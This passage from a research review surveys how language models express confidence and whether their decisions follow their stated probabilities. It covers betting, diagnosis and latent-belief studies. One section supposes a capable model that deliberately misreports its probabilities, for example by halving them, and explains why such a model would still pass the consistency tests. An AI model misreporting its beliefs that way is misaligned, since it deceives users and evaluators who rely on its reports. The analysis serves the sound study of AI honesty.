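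Kim and Kang supplied the answer themselves and had the model write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same confidence. They gave an answer to a different question a confidence of only 0.183, so they did respond to the content, but mostly to whether the answer was the right kind for the question.

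The wording of an answer affected stated confidence more than its correctness did. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. When a model answered wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one. Familiar phrasing may therefore raise stated confidence even when it doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

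### Asking the model to think again

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) used persistence, a model's tendency to keep its answer when asked to reconsider, as another implicit measure of confidence. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on causal judgements, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles.

Each model answered about 70% of the 187 causal questions correctly. The table compares the share of answers for which the model stated a confidence of at least 95 out of 100 with the share it kept when asked to reconsider.

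| Model | Confidence of 95 or more | Kept after "Please think again carefully" | Kept after stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 86% | 13% | 98% |

The request in the last column also explained that double-checking was routine. That explanation alone made the models less likely to change their answers, and stating a confidence score beforehand strengthened the effect. Mistral Large 2 went from changing nearly every answer to keeping nearly every answer. That swing is too large to reflect a change in its confidence about the causal questions, so persistence measures how a model responds to the request as well as any doubt about its answer.

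Answers that the models kept after a plain request to reconsider were more often right than those they changed, and the models kept answers more often when token probability was higher. Stated confidence was less useful on the fallacy questions, where GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a score of 100 but were right only 62% to 70% of the time.

A model can seem good at correcting itself if it is asked to reconsider only its wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers about fallacies, but it also changed 83% of its right ones. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". Their results support this for the models of 2024, although some of the incoherence comes from treating a model's persistence in an answer as confidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026) studies the same question using prompts that challenge the model's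 answers.

### Words instead of numbers

Models often express doubt in words such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give numbers for 11 of these expressions and compared the answers with the average across 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. A reader may therefore take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model would assign to it.

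Another test had models translate probabilities into words and back. A model might describe 83% as "very likely" and, in a separate call, translate "very likely" as 90%, an error of seven points. GPT-5.5 had an average error of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.6. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 points. Four models did worse, all of them small: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

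A model that translates a phrase such as "very likely" into the right probability may still misuse the phrase in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a value to each phrase according to whether the answers containing it were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, "almost certain" received 0.68, compared with 0.92 from people, and "very likely" received 0.36, compared with 0.85. "Likely" received 0, but these fitted scores are not accuracy rates, so this doesn't mean that every answer containing it was wrong. Using the fitted values made the phrases better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.41, which is worse than guessing, to about 0.6.

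### Which measure to use, and what reasoning changes

For short answers without written reasoning, token probability is usually better than stated confidence for ranking answers, provided the researcher measures it with the same prompt that produced them. Researchers need to correct it using questions with known answers before treating it as a percentage, and Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context does not carry over to another. Stated confidence is the better guide when token probabilities are available only after a bare question, and it may be the only one when a provider hides token probabilities and repeated calls cost too much.

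Written-out reasoning weakens the case for using token probability as a measure of confidence, because the reasoning may settle the answer before the model gives it. Pawitan and Holmes point out that a near-certain probability for "yes" may be justified given the words before it, but doesn't account for how likely those words were.

A model that states a percentage after reasoning could take into account the doubts raised in that reasoning. Duan and colleagues cite studies in which chain of thought improved the calibration of stated confidence. In a small test by Matta and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. But their Qwen model also reasoned before answering, and it still said it was close to certain on questions it often got wrong.

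The training behind reasoning models may be part of the problem, since *Position* cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Further training can partly correct this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a method called CalibSFT reduced calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions similar to those in its training, and from 30.5% to a still substantial 18.2% on others. The paper calculates these errors from the average percentage stated in the runs that reached the most common answer, so the improvement is in stated confidence.

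For a reasoning model, agreement among complete, separate runs is the safest of the three measures because it includes variation in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. It multiplies the compute needed by the number of runs, and it doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, a model that answers 1931 in all 20 runs has 100% agreement even if the bridge opened in 1930.

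## Whether decisions follow the stated probability

People who ask a model for a probability usually have a decision to make, and sometimes they let the model make it. An assistant that triages patients or places trades will state a probability when asked, but its choices may not be based on that number. If it puts a patient's risk at 30% and then acts as though the risk were 60%, a doctor can't use the stated risk to predict or explain its choices.

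### What a choice reveals

Statisticians have long inferred probabilities from choices. Wilder's *do llms have beliefs* cites Savage's theorem, a classical result in decision theory. It shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it had probabilities and a utility for each outcome (a number for how much it values that outcome), and chose the option with the highest average utility under those probabilities. We can call those probabilities its beliefs, even if it never states them.

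A choice also depends on the agent's values. A model that states a 30% risk and recommends treatment may be acting on a higher probability than it stated, or it may weigh a missed illness more than 2.3 times as heavily as a needless treatment.

In experiments with people, researchers narrow this down by paying for accurate answers, because they can assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues point out that a simulated reward is hard to make credible to a language model. Researchers have instead tried telling the model what to value, estimating what it values from its choices, and looking for tests that don't depend on what it values.

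### Betting against a market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested models on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. After obtaining a model's probability for an event, the researchers gave it $100 and the market's odds, and told it to bet to maximise a utility function they specified.

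They used two utility functions. Under the linear one, every dollar counts the same, so the model should stake everything on the side it considers underpriced. Under the logarithmic one, each extra dollar counts for less, and the best stake follows a rule known as the Kelly criterion. If the model's probability of Yes is $p$ and the market's is $m$, it should stake this share of its money on Yes when $p$ is higher:

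$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}.$$

The market probability of Yes on the revenue question was 45.4%. A model that assigned Yes a 60% probability should therefore have bet about $27 on Yes, and one that assigned it 40% should have bet about $12 on No.

In a preliminary test, Pal and colleagues offered seven models bets on a fair coin when the market priced heads at 25%. The right bet under logarithmic utility is a third of the money on heads, and most of the models could bet correctly in such artificial cases. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

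On the real questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time. Many, including the GPT models, bet against that side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been.

The side a model bets on is better evidence than the size of its bet. To get the size right, a model has to adopt the utility function in the prompt and do the arithmetic. But anyone who wants more money and has to bet will choose the side they consider underpriced, however cautious they are. Random variation does not fully explain the mismatches either. If a model's probability shifts by a few points each time, it will sometimes cross the market price, but this alone would lower agreement towards 50%, not below it. The models also chose sides consistently, with a correlation of about 85–90% between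 their choices under the two utility functions.

So something other than the measured probability was steadily influencing the bets. It need not have been a second, conflicting belief:

- One of the two measures of probability was the weight on "T" when the model had to answer T or F. Like the weight on "yes", this can be close to zero for an event that the model considers 30% likely. If the model then bet on Yes at a market price of 20%, it would be acting sensibly but would count as inconsistent. This objection does not apply to the other measure, a stated number between 0 and 1.
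- The betting prompt shows the market's odds and asks the model to form its own estimate, so the model may have changed its mind. The first version of the paper describes this prompt as calling the market fair, which would be a reason to adopt its price. The prompt printed in a later version calls the market inefficient.
- The printed prompt illustrates the Kelly criterion with a single example, a bet of $18.3 on Yes. A model that leaned on the example would favour Yes whatever it had stated earlier. Using a No example for half the questions would show whether this happened.

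Pal and colleagues also report that, when they measured probability by the weight on T, better-calibrated models tended to bet less consistently, with rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two utility functions. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these figures are compatible with no relationship.

### Other tests by the same researchers

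Pal and colleagues also studied whether a model keeps an answer when a user says the answer is wrong. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers kept. A correlation of +1 means the share rose with each step up in confidence, and −1 means it fell with each step.

Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. These scores use token weights as the measure of confidence, so they compare choices with implicit probabilities and don't directly test whether choices follow stated ones. The scores can also depend heavily on the measure of confidence. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89 with token weights but 0.64 with agreement among 100 sampled answers.

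The later version of the paper applies the same idea to a search tool. The prompt tells the model to use the tool only if it is unsure, so a consistent model should search less often when its confidence is higher.

In the first version, the researchers also tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly. They showed each model part of a patient's record, measured its implicit probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to calculate what the second probability should have been given the model's earlier answers. The typical gap between the measured and calculated probabilities was about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the implicit probability predicted diabetes less well after the model had seen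 the whole record than when it had seen only part.

### Contracts and penalties

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, concluded that models' decisions mostly follow their stated probabilities, whereas the betting results suggest that models ignore them. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a programming task that earned $1 if the model succeeded and cost $1 if it failed. With each offer, they asked the model for its probability of success and its decision. A model that maximized its average winnings would accept whenever the probability was above 50%.

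Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would then earn nothing on average, the same as declining every one. All the models were overconfident, and their average stated probability stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. But when the researchers estimated a utility function for each model from its choices, they found the decisions approximately rational given the stated probabilities. On this account, the models lost money because their stated probabilities were too high, not because their decisions departed from those probabilities.

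Two features of the design made consistency easier to achieve than in the betting test. The model gave its probability and its decision for the same offer, so it could fit one to the other, and a utility function estimated from the choices can absorb part of any mismatch between them. For example, by the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, although its stated probabilities had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong aversion to risk. But the model might instead have learned from its failures to act on a lower probability than it stated, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

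Another way to separate beliefs from values is to change the stakes and keep the question the same. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and measured how often models declined to answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point and declining earns none. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. With a nine-point penalty, that threshold rises to 90%. A model that acted on its stated confidence would therefore decline more often as the penalty rose.

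The models' behaviour changed little with the penalty. When penalties were high, they kept answering and lost far more than they would have by following a simple rule of declining whenever their stated confidence was too low for the stakes. Their stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer.

A model's confidence can still predict which questions it will decline. Kumaran and colleagues asked models the same questions first without and then with the option to abstain, and they argue that internal confidence helps cause the choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a model is shown its earlier answer and either commits to it or says that it does not know. The confidence it reported beforehand predicts this choice better than it predicts whether the answer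 is right. These findings are compatible with the insensitivity to penalties, because a model can decline the questions it is least sure of without declining more of them when the penalty for mistakes rises.

### A near-rational agent

Yamin and colleagues look for tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences. They ask whether any reasonable decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made the same choices. If none could, the model did not base its choices on those probabilities.

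The answer depends on what counts as reasonable. An agent that always picks the best action is too strict a standard for a language model, whose choices vary from call to call. Yamin and colleagues instead assume an agent that chooses how often to take each action. It prefers actions with higher expected utility but pays a cost for some patterns of choice, which allows for randomness and habit. For a patient described by $x$, the agent picks the action probabilities $\lambda_a$ that maximise

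$$\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) \;-\; C(\lambda).$$

Here, $\theta$ is the patient's true condition, $P(\theta \mid x)$ is the agent's belief about it, $u(a,\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ in that condition, and $C$ is the cost. $C$ must be strictly convex, which roughly means that the agent has a single best mix of actions for any belief, but it can otherwise take many forms. For example, if $C$ measures distance from a default way of behaving, the formula describes an agent that departs from that default only when there is enough to gain. Yamin and colleagues note that many methods for tuning language models use the same trade-off.

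With another common choice of $C$, the action probabilities come from the softmax function that also turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. At a 30% risk, diagnosing the patient as ill has an expected utility of 0.3, and diagnosing the patient as healthy has one of 0.7. The agent then diagnoses illness in

$$\frac{e^{0.3}}{e^{0.3}+e^{0.7}} \approx 40\%$$

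of such cases. It is often wrong, but its choices still depend on what it believes.

The utility in the formula can depend on the action and the patient's condition, but not on anything else in the patient's description. Without this restriction, any behaviour would count as rational, since one could say that the agent likes giving this diagnosis to this patient.

### One hundred patients at 30%

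Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same report, a 30% chance of illness, and in separate conversations diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If the model is the near-rational agent above and 30% is its real belief about every patient, nothing distinguishes the 40 from the other 60 except chance. About 30% of each group should turn out to be ill. Now suppose the results are different:

| | Diagnosed as ill | Not diagnosed as ill | Total |
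|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Ill, expected if 30% was the real belief | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Ill, in the example | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The model's stated probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But half of the patients the model diagnosed are ill, compared with one in six of the others. The stated probability is therefore not sufficient, because the diagnoses contain information about the illness that it leaves out. A doctor who saw only the 30% would treat all 100 patients alike, although the diagnoses could have shown which patients were at higher risk.

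This test needs no assumption about the model's values. An agent that mainly wants to avoid missing an illness might diagnose 80 of the 100 patients, and one that mainly wants to avoid false alarms might diagnose ten. Their values affect how many patients they diagnose. But if both believe that every patient has the same 30% risk, neither has a basis for picking out the ones who are ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency holds for every agent covered by their formula, and show that it also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities in the ways psychologists have described in people.

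We can measure the size of a failure by how much knowing the choice improves predictions. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. Predicting 30% for every patient in the example gives an error of 0.21. Using the diagnosis too, and predicting 50% for the first group and 17% for the second, lowers the error by about 13%, to 0.183.

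One objection is that a model might treat some patients differently for reasons other than risk. Suppose it gives every patient a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses older patients more often because it considers a missed illness worse for them. If older patients are ill more often, its diagnoses will predict illness even though the difference came from its values and not its beliefs about risk. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observer could tell whether values or beliefs caused the difference. They choose to count anything in the decision that predicts the condition as part of the model's belief.

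### Choices that shift with the report

The second condition is that the model's choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises, since a report can be sufficient and still have no influence on what the model does. With two actions, this is simple to check. If the model diagnoses illness more often at a stated probability of 40% than at 20%, it should not diagnose it less often at 60% than at 40%.

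With a third action, such as declining to make a diagnosis, the share of cases in which the model takes a given action can reasonably rise and then fall as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number $d_a$, how much more the action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If $q_a(p)$ is the share for action $a$ at stated probability $p$, the average $\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$ must never fall as $p$ rises.

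For example, a diagnosis of illness could be scored as 1, declining to diagnose as 0.5, and a diagnosis of health as 0. Suppose the model diagnoses illness in 10% of cases and declines in 30% when it states a 20% probability of illness, and diagnoses illness in 20% and declines in 60% when it states 40%. The average score rises from 0.25 to 0.50, so the choices move in the same direction as the stated probability.

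Nobody knows what numbers a model would assign to these actions, so the researchers use a program to find the ones that fit best. It sorts the cases into five groups by stated probability and looks for numbers between 0 and 1 that make the average rise from each group to the next wherever the choices differ. The score is the smallest of these rises under the best-fitting numbers. A positive score is a strict pass, zero means the choices never clearly reverse as the stated probability rises, and a negative score means no set of numbers can make the choices consistent.

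Because of this freedom, a model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated risk rose would also pass. The program could give the higher number to a diagnosis of health, and the model's choices would then be consistent with those of someone who wanted to get diagnoses wrong. The test establishes that choices change regularly with the stated risk, but an observer still has to check the direction of the change.

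### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data: heart records from a New York hospital, to identify structural heart disease, and a US government health survey, to identify diabetes or prediabetes. The other two, on fever in children and colic in crying infants, used probability models that a paediatrics expert had built. Each task had 200 cases, and each language model answered every case five times.

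The four model settings were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In one conversation, the model read a description of a patient and stated the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same description, said whether it could decide, and gave the decision it would make if it had to. The researchers classified these replies into three actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling it out and deferring.

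All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the strict test of sufficiency. This test estimates conditional mutual information, which is zero when the action adds no information beyond the report. The estimates ranged from 0.019 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.422 for Llama-4 Scout on crying infants, and every 95% confidence interval lay above zero.

A strict test can detect differences too small to matter, so the researchers also measured how much knowing the action improved predictions. They trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, first on the stated probability alone and then on both the probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the prediction error. Asterisks mark reductions whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero.

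| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4* | 9.9* | 22.4* | 14.6* |
| Crying infants | 6.3 | 6.9* | −3.5 | 11.1* |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9* | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1* |
| *Average* | *6.15* | *4.89* | *5.11* | *15.19* |

The action therefore helped clearly in half of the 16 combinations. The intervals for the average reduction include zero for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for fever and diabetes but much less fair for heart disease, where the action reduced the error by 10% to 22% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The reduction was 13% in the example with 100 patients, where the diagnosis separated a risk of one in two from a risk of one in six.

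The near-zero figures for diabetes are not necessarily a good sign, because a model that gives almost every patient the same diagnosis could also produce them. Its choices would carry almost no information about individual patients, so the reported probability would look sufficient whatever its quality.

Nine of the 16 combinations strictly met the second condition. Six, including all four for diabetes, were only weakly consistent because their intervals included zero. The one violation, by Llama-4 Scout on fever, was tiny, with a score of −0.011. Llama-4 Scout also had the highest score, 0.266 on crying infants, the task on which its reports left out the most information by the strict measure. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated probabilities closely and still contain much information that those probabilities omit.

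### Why a report might fail

Poor calibration does not explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often the conditions occurred, keeping their order, and all 16 combinations still failed the strict test. The estimated information in the action increased in most cases. The adjustment itself may have caused part of that increase, because it can merge neighbouring probabilities and so remove distinctions in the original reports.

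Yamin and colleagues say that an agent whose actions predict more than its reports must "know more than they say", but noise in the reports could produce the same result. When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its stated probability for the same patient had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points on average. Two patients whose averages over many calls are 20% and 40% might therefore both receive 30% in one call. The diagnosis comes from another call, so it provides a second, independent reading of the same underlying estimate and would improve predictions even if the model used identical information both times.

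A second report would improve predictions for the same reason. Researchers could check this by comparing the gain from adding the diagnosis with that from adding another stated probability, or by averaging the five reports for each patient before running the test. Yamin and colleagues report neither check. For a user who asks only once, the practical result is the same, since a single number leaves out information the model could have provided, but the remedy would be to ask several times.

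The repeated answers may also have affected the strict test. In the random forest comparison, the researchers kept each patient's five answers together, so the program was never trained on one answer and tested on another from the same patient. They don't describe doing this for the estimates of mutual information. Five answers about one patient share the same outcome and often the same diagnosis, which can make a chance match look like a pattern. The reductions in prediction error are therefore more reliable evidence.

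Wording matters for some models as well. In another version of the prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the model that they would score its probability by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the reports shifted about as much as they did between repeats of the original prompt. Those of Llama-4 Scout shifted by about 22 percentage points, compared with ten between repeats, so its stated probability depended heavily on how the question was put. (A separate check of whether the probabilities obeyed the law of total probability gave a different ranking of the models.)

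The tasks also involve decisions only in a limited sense. The prompt asks whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition, with no treatment to choose and no consequences for a mistake. Answering "yes" is close to stating that the probability is above 50%, so the test partly compares two ways of reporting a probability. If the model had to order an operation or send the patient home, its decisions might follow its stated probability more or less closely than they do here.

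### What passing cannot show

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are the most that anyone can test from reports and choices alone without assuming what the agent values. If both hold, some near-rational agent that sincerely believes the stated probabilities would produce exactly the same data. (This result relaxes the requirement on $C$ slightly.) The model may not be such an agent, so passing means only that the test has not refuted the reports.

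A capable model that deliberately misreports could therefore pass. For example, it might halve every probability before stating it, reporting 30% when it believes 60%. Its report would still be sufficient, because anyone who knew the rule could recover the original number, and its choices would still shift steadily as the report rose. If it diagnoses illness whenever it believes the risk is above 60%, an observer will see it do so whenever it states more than 30%, and will wrongly conclude that it places unusual weight on not missing an illness.

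If this model's real estimates were accurate, a calibration check would expose it, because about 60% of the patients to whom it assigned a 30% chance of illness would turn out to be ill. That check requires known outcomes. Like the other two tests, it also covers only the kinds of case the researchers included, so a model that reported honestly on those cases and misreported on others would pass all three.

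## Whether one degree of belief explains both reports and decisions

A stated probability can leave out some of the information behind a model's choices and still account for most of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's behaviour a single number can explain. They gave nine models the same cases under 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and some for a decision, and tried to predict each answer from other answers. They largely succeeded for the strongest models, which is the main evidence that the gap between stated probabilities and decisions can be small.

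### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

The study draws on the philosophical view called interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines this as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be simpler than its rivals and predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones. By this standard, people have beliefs and desires but apples do not. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that any system we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is "in the fullest ...".

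The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder ask only whether treating a model as if it had a degree of belief helps an observer predict it. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

Even the word "beliefs" provokes objections. In Jessica's (2026) satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker on medical decisions by language models gives up the word for one substitute after another, ending with "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker's best reply is that people's reported probabilities also change with the method of asking, often break the rules of probability, and don't always explain what people do. Smolin and Wilder make the same point. This counters the claim that inconsistency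 alone rules out belief, but it gives no reason to think that models have beliefs. An interpretationist needs successful predictions to show that they do.

### One hidden number per case

For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, Smolin and Wilder assume a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. They assume that each of the model's answers depends on $z$ and on chance, and they infer $z$ from the answers taken together.

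When a prompt asks for a probability, they assume that the model's answers vary around $z$ and average out to it. When a prompt asks for a decision, the odds that the model acts depend on how far $z$ is above or below a threshold $t$. Their formula is equivalent to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{\Pr(\text{not act})} = \left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The threshold is the degree of belief $z$ at which the model acts half the time, and $\beta$ sets how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose the threshold is 20%. With $\beta$ at 4, the model acts in 76% of calls when $z$ is 25% and in 4% when $z$ is 10%. With $\beta$ at 1, those figures are 57% and 31%, so its choices are much weaker evidence about $z$. The researchers estimate a separate threshold and $\beta$ for each decision prompt from the data.

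They require $\beta$ to be positive, so a higher degree of belief can never make the model less likely to act. Without such restrictions the test would be meaningless, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers. They also tried using two hidden numbers per case and replacing the formula with more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

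The researchers estimated the curves on about 64% of the cases, used another 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and kept the remaining 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

### Sixteen answers about each case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical domain, the model reads a person's profile from a US government health survey, such as that of a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no history of high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. The unknown is whether he has chronic kidney disease, and the decision is whether to screen him.

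The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The cases come from transcripts of games between language models. The model gets the information available to one of the ordinary players and has to judge whether a particular player is a werewolf. The main decision is whether to eliminate that player, assuming this is the last vote of the game.

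In the third domain, the model forecasts the results of social-science experiments. In one experiment, some participants read a news story about rising share prices, while others read a story about mobile phone networks. All of them then said whether blue-collar workers had become better or worse off. The model judges whether the first group's average answer was higher and decides which version researchers should use in a new experiment.

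Each case comes with the same set of prompts, shown here for kidney disease.

| Type of prompt | Number | What the model has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Verbal scale | 1 | One of five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Range | 1 | One of five ranges of probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen or do not screen |
| Stated threshold | 4 | The same, with an instruction to screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
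| Stated costs | 4 | The same, where a missed case is 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise |

The nine models were three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra. Smolin and Wilder sampled at temperature 1 and asked for reasoning before the answer in every prompt. They dropped a model's case if they could not extract all 16 answers. This removed few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its Werewolf score covers only the cases on which it followed every format.

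### Matched bets, costs and thresholds

The last three types of prompt describe the same choice in different words. For a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one, the decision threshold is

$$\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

The table shows what a model that puts the risk at 25% should do.

| Points won if ill | Threshold | Average gain at 25% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | +4.00 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | +1.50 | Accept |
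| 4 | 20% | +0.25 | Accept |
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.25 | Decline |

The cost prompts lead to the same choices. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening, not screening has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4, or 1, and screening has an expected loss of 0.75, so the model should screen. If a missed case is only twice as bad, the expected loss of not screening falls to 0.50, so the model should not screen. A model that states 25% and acts on it would therefore say yes to nine of the 12 matched prompts and no to the three with the 33.3% threshold.

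The three wordings differ in how much the decision can depend on the model's own preferences. Risk aversion could explain declining the bet at $r = 4$, but it can't explain decisions under the threshold prompts, because the user has supplied the rule.

All four thresholds are at or below a third, so a model should say yes to every matched prompt whether it gives a player a 50% or a 90% chance of being a werewolf. The design doesn't test decisions that call for near-certainty, such as whether to remove an organ.

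### How well one number predicts the answers

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model's answers to them differed. Guessing scores 0.5.

For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, which means that given one patient for whom a model accepted a bet and another for whom it declined, the predictions would correctly identify the patient for whom it accepted 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability broadly rose with a model's score on a general index of capability.

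In a stricter test, the researchers could not learn in advance how a model treats the type of prompt being predicted. They estimated the curves from two of the three matched wordings and predicted choices under the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but lost much of their accuracy for weaker models. From a strong model's decisions about kidney screening, one can therefore predict fairly well how it will bet in a game of Werewolf.

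Users rarely have 15 answers from which to infer a 16th, so the most practical result is about predictions from the stated probability alone. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, these predictions achieved more than 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions based on all the other answers. If the full set gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.86, the ratio would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%, since chance is 0.5. A ratio this high means that further questions would add little for someone trying to predict the model. It does not mean that the stated probability predicts 90% of decisions correctly.

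### Shifted thresholds

A model can rank cases consistently and still act at the wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder checked this by comparing the threshold given in each prompt with the one they inferred from the model's choices. Among the three models whose thresholds they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra was closest to the threshold it was given, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

The weaker models also used different thresholds for equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under a stated threshold or stated costs. Smolin and Wilder don't call this reluctance to bet irrational. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

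A model's stated probabilities and its bets can seem to conflict even when a single degree of belief explains both. For example, a weak model might state 25% for one patient and 60% for another, but accept a bet with a 20% threshold only for the second. Refusing the first bet seems inconsistent, since 25% is above the threshold. But if the model always requires about 40% before it bets, it has misapplied the odds while acting on the same beliefs it reports, and an observer who knew this habit could predict its choices.

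The results are still hard to reconcile with those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against the side their own probabilities favoured. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o and others from the same period. The tests also differ in difficulty. In the betting test, the market's probability may be only a few points from the model's own, so the model can easily pick the wrong side. Concordance counts every correctly ordered pair, including easy pairs such as a patient at 2% and another at 60%, so a model can score 0.9 and still be unreliable near the threshold.

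### One model or one conversation

A language model can reason differently about the same patient each time, so it is unclear whether a degree of belief belongs to the model or to one conversation with it. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this virtual entity.

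Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason about the question five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 25 answers per case. Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike, and typically about half of the variation within a case depended on which reasoning the model had sampled.

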